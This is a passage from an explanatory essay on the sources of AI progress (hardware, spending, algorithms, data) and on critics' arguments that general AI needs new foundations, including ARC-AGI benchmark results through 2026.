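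All this made unusual designs much easier to try. In Zoph and Le's automated search, for example, the controller proposed 12,800 networks, too many for anyone to have derived their gradients by hand.

### FlashAttention

By the 2020s, GPUs were far faster, but moving data still wasted much of their time. A transformer compares every word's query with every word's key, so a text of 10,000 words needs a table of 100 million scores. The usual software wrote this table to the GPU's large main memory and then read it back several times, because the table doesn't fit in the small, fast memory beside the cores.

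In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which never stores the full table. If a word has scores s_j for the other words, and those words have values v_j, attention computes

Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j)

The software can build up both sums piece by piece. It loads a few hundred words into the fast memory, adds their contributions to the two sums, discards the scores and loads the next few hundred. It rescales the sums along the way to keep the numbers from getting too large, and after the last piece it divides one sum by the other. The result is the same as before, apart from rounding.

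Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the amount of arithmetic. The usual measures of algorithmic progress count arithmetic operations, so they don't include this gain. But FlashAttention makes it practical to process much longer texts, and a model that can process a whole book at once can do tasks that a model limited to a few pages can't.

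### The hardware lottery

Automatic differentiation works well only if a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error. An if–then rule either applies or it doesn't, so there is usually no slope to follow, and a system of such rules gains little from PyTorch. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives many examples of this kind. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

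For decades, the available hardware and software suited neural networks poorly. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that handle logical rules well but are awkward for neural networks. Several of the special computers built in the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were also designed for logic. Ordinary CPUs were very slow at large matrix multiplications because data had to move to and from memory through a single channel. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by 1989, and in "The Hardware Lottery" Hooker attributes much of the delay that followed to hardware. But AlexNet also needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989.

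Hardware now favors neural networks and may be holding back other ideas. Hooker's example is *capsule networks*, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because their steps don't reduce to large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Developers might neglect it because chips suit transformers so well.

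The cost of developing chips makes this hard to change. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. It pays off only if people use it for at least three years, so chip designers prefer models that already have customers. For most of the general-purpose computer era, even narrow AI rarely had its own chips. Chess was an exception because companies wanted the publicity of beating a champion.

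*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips still in development gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Neural networks eventually succeeded on graphics chips designed for video games, so losing the hardware lottery needn't be permanent. But this example is reassuring partly because it is a success, and a promising idea that never found suitable hardware wouldn't appear in the history.

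Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may be both slow and not very good. Her argument makes the success of large neural networks weaker evidence that no other route could have led to general AI, but it doesn't show that any particular route would have.

### How much came from chips, spending and algorithms?

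Hardware and algorithms have often contributed similar amounts to progress in narrow programs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review of chess, Go and several other problems, in which better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The review's author considered these estimates optimistic, because people tend to notice the problems on which progress is fast.

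Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, so higher spending and better chips roughly account for the growth, with spending contributing more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

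The contribution of algorithms is much less certain, because researchers usually infer it from the improvement that computing can't explain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the computing used grew by a factor of about a million. Using another method, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. They never observed a gain as large as 22,000 times in their data, and they couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

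Gundlach and colleagues tested the individual improvements by experiment. In small training runs of about 10^15 arithmetic operations, a modern transformer needed only about a sixth of the computing of an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. But the advantage grew with size. When the researchers extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the computing budget they assumed for 2023, they got these gains since 2012:

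| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Counted in doublings, the first two changes accounted for 88% of the total. The comparison measures operations rather than hours, so it leaves out the other advantage of transformers. They can process many words in parallel on a GPU, while recurrent networks have to process them one at a time. The transformer therefore didn't succeed only because it happened to suit the available hardware, although most of its advantage appears only at sizes that fast chips made practical.

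The figure of 352 is an extrapolation across about five powers of ten, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change it a lot. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 6,930.) Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. Based on tests of each one alone, four later refinements to the transformer should have improved efficiency 3.43 times, but together they improved it only 1.33 times.

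Better text may matter more than either paper accounts for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's best-known public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains seem to overlap quite a bit, though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, but their figure for both together is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, and that the main benefit of better methods, including FlashAttention, was to make larger training runs possible.

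Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that better algorithms and data together make training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Combining this with the growth in spending and chip performance gives the following shares, again counted in doublings:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Better chips | More spending | Algorithms and data |
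|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 10 times | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 50 times | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Within Epoch AI's range, spending could be the largest source of progress or a distant second. Studies can also arrive at similar figures while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months, and points out that two are about training models while the third is about running them.

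### Why the shares don't measure narrow AI's contribution

Even exact shares would depend on how one divides the credit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training, then

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose both start at 10 and rise to 100:

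| | A = 10 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **T = 10** | 100 | 100 |
| **T = 100** | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If computing power increases first, it multiplies capability by 10, and better algorithms then multiply it by 10 again, so each gets half the credit. If the algorithms improve first, capability doesn't change until computing power increases, so computing gets all the credit. Ho and colleagues used a method that averages over the possible orders, which would give algorithms a quarter of the credit in this example. That convention is reasonable, but it doesn't mean three quarters of the progress would have happened without the better algorithms.

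The measured gains from better algorithms also depend on hardware. In the small training runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared, the transformer and its refinements gave about a sixfold gain. Without the chips that made large training runs possible, they would have looked like a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computing to grow.

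Each of these categories combines contributions from narrow AI with contributions from other sources. "Better chips" includes GPUs, which came from games, and TPUs, which Google first built for narrow models. "Algorithms" includes the transformer, which came from translation, and later changes made specifically for general language models. "Spending" includes money that companies earned from narrow AI and other products, and money from investors who hoped for general AI. Finding narrow AI's share would require dividing each category by origin, which the published estimates don't do.

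They also leave out whatever existed at the start. Backpropagation and the first GPUs were available before 2012, so they get no share, even though every later gain depended on them. Ho and colleagues measured progress by how well models predict Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. This is a good way to compare language models over a decade, but it can't show how much any of these sources added to the range of tasks a model can do.

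## Does generality need different foundations?

People who divide the credit for progress between chips, spending and algorithms assume that the field has been moving towards general AI. Many critics have long denied this. They accept that narrow systems keep improving, but think general intelligence requires something that work on single tasks won't produce, such as the ability to invent explanations or to keep learning indefinitely. Language models have seriously weakened some of these arguments but barely affected others.

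### The monkey that climbed a tree

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers treated early success as a sign that the rest would follow, which he called the *first-step fallacy*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of researchers who believed they were "inching along a continuum", so that any improvement to a program counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

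The comparison works because the monkey does get closer to the moon by climbing. If researchers scored monkeys by height, the scores would go up with every taller tree, but they wouldn't show that trees have a maximum height or that the rest of the journey requires a rocket.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the belief in such a continuum as the first of four fallacies about AI. Her examples are IBM's Watson, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the missing ingredient is common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. Without it, a network may learn a shortcut that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, it might identify cows by the grass they usually stand on and then miss a cow on a beach.

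Mitchell also blames the words researchers use. In a talk summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she discussed programs that extract information from text. If people call this "reading", they may credit the program with everything else human readers can do.

Of Mitchell's three examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to little, but GPT-3 led fairly directly to ChatGPT. People who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence therefore had a better case than she allowed. This doesn't undermine the first-step argument, which concerns what people can infer from an early success. A first step can be in the right direction even if nobody yet has good grounds for thinking so.

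One way to check is to see whether systems that get better at the narrow task also get better at others. Chess programs improved at chess without improving at other tasks, but the language models that predict text best have generally also been better at translation, arithmetic and programming. Dreyfus made a much stronger claim than Bar-Hillel's. As late as 2012 he saw no reason to believe that AI was possible at all, and a machine with ordinary common sense would refute that. Current models have a good deal of common sense, though they still make mistakes that no adult would.

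### Whose intelligence is it?

Some people popularised the term AGI because they thought most of their colleagues were taking the wrong approach. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" that arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else.

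Peter Voss, who runs the company Aigo.ai, makes the case against narrow work in Towards Data Science. He mainly argues that the intelligence in a narrow system belongs to its engineer. He thinks machine learning changes this very little, because people still choose and label the data, pick the network and tune its settings for one application. He lists abilities that a general system needs, including learning from a single example, long-term memory, planning and monitoring its own thinking. An engineer who leaves one out of the design can't "bolt it on" later. Engineers also can't simply combine separate narrow systems, because these store knowledge in incompatible forms. Voss thinks developers can easily go the other way, from a general design to narrow applications.

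Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, gives a reason why progress toward it might be hard to see. He argues that the parts of a mind help one another when they get stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. For example, a planner that runs out of ideas might get one from memory, and perception might correct a mistaken memory. A system with four of the five parts it needs might then perform hardly better than one with two, so benchmark scores would be a poor guide to how close it was to general intelligence. But this also makes the theory hard to disprove, because if a system based on it performs badly, Goertzel can always answer that a part is missing.

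Pei Wang goes further and defines intelligence as adapting to the world with too little knowledge and too few resources. On this definition a program that already has a complete method for its task doesn't need intelligence, so perfecting the method brings general AI no closer. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, revises its beliefs with every observation. It stores two numbers for each belief:

frequency = w⁺ / w  and  confidence = w / (w + k)

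Here w is the number of relevant observations, w⁺ is the number that were favourable, and k is a constant, usually 1. After one black raven, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of 0.5. If nine of the first ten ravens are black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so the system can always learn more. But NARS has mostly worked on small problems and has far less breadth than a language model.

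Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, objects to the way engineers build AI systems, which he compares to construction workers laying every brick by hand. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, works out which features of a room matter, anticipates how rooms will vary and specifies what the robot should do in each case. The designers of a thermostat or a medical expert system likewise decide in advance what every input means, so the system doesn't have to work out whether a piece of information is relevant.

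Thórisson wants engineers to build a small "seed" that constructs its own knowledge instead. Such a system would find patterns in inputs its designer never foresaw, revise its model of the world when predictions fail, improve its own methods of learning, and keep learning after release. When he made this case in 2017, he wrote that neural networks could learn only a single task and that developers had to freeze them before release. Language models can now learn many tasks, but developers still freeze nearly all of them before release.

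A general system that engineers had built entirely by hand would refute Thórisson and Voss, but language models aren't a clear example. Their developers write a fairly short training program but no rules for translating or summarising. In that respect a language model resembles Thórisson's seed more than his brick wall. But people still choose its data and rewards, and its growth mostly stops at release.

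### Explanations

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that general AI needs the ability to create new explanations, which existing programs lack. For most of his life, every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with 19. A program that extended past patterns would have predicted that this would continue, and more observations would only have strengthened that prediction. Deutsch knew the pattern would break because he knew what the numbers meant. He thought that nobody understood how people create explanations, and that better programs would bring general AI no closer until somebody did.

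The calendar example is too easy now, because any language model can give the year after 1999. Deutsch could reply that the model learned this from people who already had the explanation. A better test would be whether a model can produce an explanation that nobody has yet. In a public conversation in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced by a model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, and Deutsch said he would.

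No model has done that. The closest example is probably in mathematics, where OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. A proof can contain new ideas, but mathematicians had already stated exactly what they wanted to prove. A new theory in physics usually also requires finding a better question.

### Symbols

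Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need the symbols and rules of older AI. In an early experiment that shows why, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it tended to answer 1110. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output equals the input, whatever the input is, but the network hadn't learned that kind of rule, which contains a variable.

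The reason is easy to see in the mathematics. During training, the change to a weight is proportional to

error × input

The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The network had learned only that the last digit of the answer is always 0.

Marcus was right about this network, but the failure came from its design. A network that uses the same weights for every digit can learn how to copy from the other positions and will then copy the last digit correctly. The attention mechanism in transformers is good at copying a word from wherever it appears. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun have made a similar reply to Marcus, arguing that networks can learn to manipulate symbols, so people need not build them in by hand.

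Early language models made many mistakes that Marcus's side could cite. For example, GPT-3 rejected a statement of the form "if A and B, then A", where A was the claim that the moon consists of green cheese and B was the claim that cows chew cud. Every statement of this form is true, but GPT-3 seems to have reacted to the false claim about the moon. Recent models rarely make this kind of mistake.

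It has become hard to say what would refute Marcus. Many language models now write and run a program when they need an exact answer, and the software that runs the program follows symbolic rules. Marcus can call this the kind of hybrid he recommended, while his opponents can say that a network learned when to use that software. Testing the same model with and without such tools, on problems that require many exact steps, would be more informative. If it did equally well without them, his case would be much weaker.

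### Worlds and bodies

LeCun has his own proposal for new foundations, besides arguing that human intelligence is specialised. He thinks a system should learn a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. If s is the present state and a is an action, the model predicts the next state

s′ = f(s, a)

To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. A robot that can predict how cups move could stack them and then clear the table without retraining, because only the goal has changed. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, therefore see world models as a promising way to handle new tasks. They expect systems to get their general knowledge from self-supervised learning, in which the data supply the correct answers, such as the next word in a text.

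Language models already use self-supervised learning, so this part of the foundation isn't new. LeCun's disagreement is mostly about what to predict. A video of a tree contains thousands of leaves, and nobody can predict, or needs to predict, exactly how they will move. He wants networks to predict a summary of the next scene that leaves out such details. DeepMind's MuZero did something similar for games by learning to predict only the consequences of a move that matter for planning.

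He has also argued that a system that writes one word at a time is bound to go wrong. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the system never recovers, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, this is about 37% for 100 words and 0.004% for 1,000. But developers have since trained models to write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, which made them better at mathematics. The models often go back and revise mistaken steps, so the assumption that they never recover from a mistake was wrong.

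A related argument is that intelligence needs a body. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sets it out in a chapter on robots and other embodied systems in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Writers leave out what every reader knows, such as that a full cup spills when it tips, and someone who only watches videos can't test what would happen if they acted differently. According to the chapter, bodies give systems a way to test such causes and effects but aren't strictly necessary for it.

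These arguments would lose most of their force if a model trained mainly on text could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as one that had learned from acting. They would be much stronger if systems built around world models overtook language models, first at physical tasks and then at others.

### The survey of 2025

AAAI also surveyed its community, and the result is probably the most quoted evidence that the critics are in the majority. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

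Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as the view of 76% of 475 researchers about large language models, but the survey's wording covered all current approaches. The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer questions on, so fewer may have answered the AGI questions. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the share for the AGI questions was in this range, the 76% was about 110 to 200 people, not the 361 the article implies.

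About 20% of all respondents were students. Most respondents (67%) were affiliated mainly with universities, and only 19% worked mainly in corporate research, where the strongest models were. Still, most respondents knew the field well, and 76% is a large majority even for a self-selected group.

The respondents' views on reasoning were closer to Marcus's than to the companies'. 61.8% estimated that at least half of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning. It isn't clear what these estimates mean, since there is no standard way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic.

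"Scaling up current AI approaches" is also vague. A respondent who took it to mean larger networks and more text could correctly answer "unlikely" even if language models became general, as long as the models needed new kinds of training to get there. AAAI published the results in March 2025, when developers had only recently begun to train models heavily on problems with checkable answers. Some respondents may have counted this training as a current approach and others as a new one.

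### A puzzle about green squares

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed a test on which stored knowledge should help very little. He published the first version of the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

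One of the original puzzles, in simplified form, includes a pair like this, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
Input          Output
. . G . .      . . G . .
. G . G .      . G Y G .
. . G . .      . . G . .
```

From this pair alone, the rule could be "make the middle square yellow". Other pairs have green outlines of different shapes and sizes, some with gaps. The squares inside a closed outline turn yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap stay black. So the rule is to fill every area fully enclosed by green. The new grid is much bigger and contains several outlines, and the solver must get every square right.

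Most people find this easy. They need to know what "inside" means, but they don't need any facts about the world. A lookup table of old puzzles doesn't help much, because the next puzzle might be about gravity, symmetry or counting.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces them with small games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says on its *Leaderboard* that agents have to adapt to new interactive environments as they go. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, so they have to try things out. Their score depends partly on how many actions they need compared with people.

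### From 3% to 95%

For a while these tests were among the best evidence that language models lacked something basic. Leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) cites such low scores to show that success on one benchmark is weak evidence of general intelligence. But in September 2026 a table from OpenAI listed a score of 95%.

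Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best general model scored about 0.5% around the benchmark's release. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model, at a cost of $26,000 for the whole test. The test used ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

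*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual contest, gives later results. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with programs that had to run offline and so couldn't use a company's largest model. Faisal also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved all of ARC-AGI-3 with a special adapter from the model's provider.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
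| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | leading general models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own table | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-2 contest | 2025 | winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 contest | 2026 | winner (Fields Model) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best general model | about 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 contest | 2026 | winner (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% |
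| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The rows aren't all comparable, because the contest and the general models face different hidden puzzles, and the harness makes a big difference to the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and had the software compress the record of the game when it got too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

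So the model could already do much of what the game required but kept losing its notes. This is awkward for Voss's view that missing abilities such as memory had to be part of the design from the start, since the engineers more or less added memory afterwards. The 0.5% score may also have understated what the March models could do, because both the earlier low scores and the current high ones depend partly on software outside the network.

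Predictions that systems based on language models would stay near zero on such puzzles were proved wrong within about eighteen months. This doesn't show that scaling alone was enough, because while scores rose from 3% to 95%, developers trained their models much more heavily to reason at length before answering. Faisal attributes the gains in 2026 to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Test-time adaptation means that a system adjusts itself to a puzzle while working on it, sometimes by changing its own weights. Marcus had asked for symbolic reasoning, and Wang and Thórisson for something like test-time adaptation.

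Subasioglu and Subasioglu give another reason to be careful. They argue that any score combines a system's capacity with its exposure to similar material, and that the two can't be separated afterwards. The ARC puzzles in the final test are secret, but the format is public, so developers can generate as many similar puzzles as they like. A person who had practised on a million of them would probably do well too. Long practice on the games in ARC-AGI-3 seems a less likely explanation for its scores, because they rose so soon after its release, though companies could still have trained on similar games.

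They conclude that people should judge a system by how it is organised. They list five features it should have, including the combined senses of a body, lasting goals and a way to reorganise its own knowledge. These criteria are specific enough for a system to fail them, but no performance could refute the theory behind them, because they would call a system without these features a useful mimic even if it did every job in the world. They accept this, and say they are concerned with human-like intelligence, not human-level results. Most people in this debate define general AI by the range of tasks a system can learn and do. Under that definition, the five features matter only if systems without them turn out to fail.

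### Learning after the training ends

The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models have made no progress on six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. This is difficult to defend for generalisation after the ARC results, but more plausible for continual learning and data efficiency.

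*Continual learning* means learning from experience after the main training ends, without losing earlier skills. A new employee who gets a task wrong on Monday can usually do it by Friday and still remember how a year later. But a typical language model's weights stay the same after release until its developers train it again.

Developers could retrain it every evening on the day's work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Each step changes the weights to reduce the error on the new examples, without accounting for what the weights did before. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a small model lost about a third of its science score after further training on mathematics. Mixing in old examples helps, but then each small lesson requires a lot of repetition. Developers would also have to keep checking a model that changed every day.

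The usual substitute is to leave the weights alone and give the model notes. This works well within a single task, as GPT-5.6 Sol's games show, but it may not work as well over months. If a job involves 20,000 words of reading and conversation a day, a model that can take in a million words at once runs out of room after 50 days. From then on, it has to summarise or search its notes, so someone or something has to decide what will matter later. Practice is even harder to write down, since a pianist can't replace a year at the keyboard with a description of it.

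If larger memories and better search are enough for continual learning, then it is an engineering problem, and critics can no longer cite it as a reason that general AI needs different foundations. The case for a different learning algorithm will be much stronger if models keep repeating mistakes they have notes about. Test-time adaptation is an intermediate case because it can change the model's weights, but usually only for the puzzle at hand.

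The evidence on *data efficiency* depends on what one counts. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a large language model may train on ten trillion, 100,000 times as many. LeCun has used this seemingly decisive difference to argue that text prediction is a poor way to learn.

However, LeCun has also calculated how much a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second. That gives

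16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Ten trillion words at five letters each come to 5 × 10¹³ bytes, less than half of that. He uses the figure to show that text alone is too little to learn from, but it also means that the child isn't obviously the more efficient learner, at least in bytes. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason with far less data. Evolution's contribution is even harder to count, since it prepared the brain in advance, much as pretraining prepares a model.

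ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this by comparing how quickly people and models learn one new game. By that measure, the gap between people and models has shrunk considerably in 2026. But a game takes minutes, and its score can't show whether a model would need ten examples or ten thousand to learn a profession missing from its training data.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reads the field's history differently. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power are the most effective in the long run, and that the most important of these are search and learning. He says researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first but later hinders progress. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search outperformed programs based on how people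 think about the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

The lesson counts against narrow engineering, since Sutton expects the knowledge that people put into a chess program or an expert system to become useless. He agrees with Voss on this, but the lesson also counts against many of the proposed replacements. Sutton would expect a simpler method with more computing to overtake a system designed around symbols, schemas or a particular list of mental faculties. He thinks the contents of minds are too complicated for people to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

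Sutton's rule is less useful as advice on what to do next, because someone has to invent the methods that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at large sizes the transformer needed hundreds of times less computing than the networks it replaced. A laboratory that had only bought more chips for the old design would have fallen far behind. The rule also doesn't identify the right general method in advance. A world model that learns from video would fit the rule as well as a larger language model does.

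Many people took the success of language models as the lesson's best confirmation, but Sutton disagreed. In a 2025 interview, he said that these models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them in turn. Developers now train language models on the results of the models' own attempts, but mostly before release and on problems that people have chosen.

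### Was the language model a new foundation?

Until the late 2010s, teams usually collected data for the specific task they wanted a system to do, such as translations for a translator or summaries for a summariser. Developers of language models instead trained one network on a huge variety of text with a single simple objective, and turned to the separate tasks only afterwards.

Critics of narrow AI can reasonably claim this as a change of foundations. Voss wrote that general designs can lead to narrow applications but not the other way round, and companies now routinely adapt a general model to a particular job. He was largely right about the direction, although in the same article he said deep learning was in many ways the opposite of what general intelligence needs. Thórisson wanted systems whose skills nobody had specified one by one, and language models have many such skills.

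Defenders of narrow work have an equally good claim. Next-word prediction was once a modest research task, and important parts of the network came from work on translation and images. The network still learns by gradient descent, and its designers used no theory of explanation, common sense or consciousness.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a foundation. Language models took their networks and learning algorithms from narrow AI with fairly few changes, but the choice of what to train them on was a real departure. Deutsch and Wang would use neither as the test, because they think a system still lacks the foundation that matters if it doesn't create explanations or can't keep learning from its own experience.
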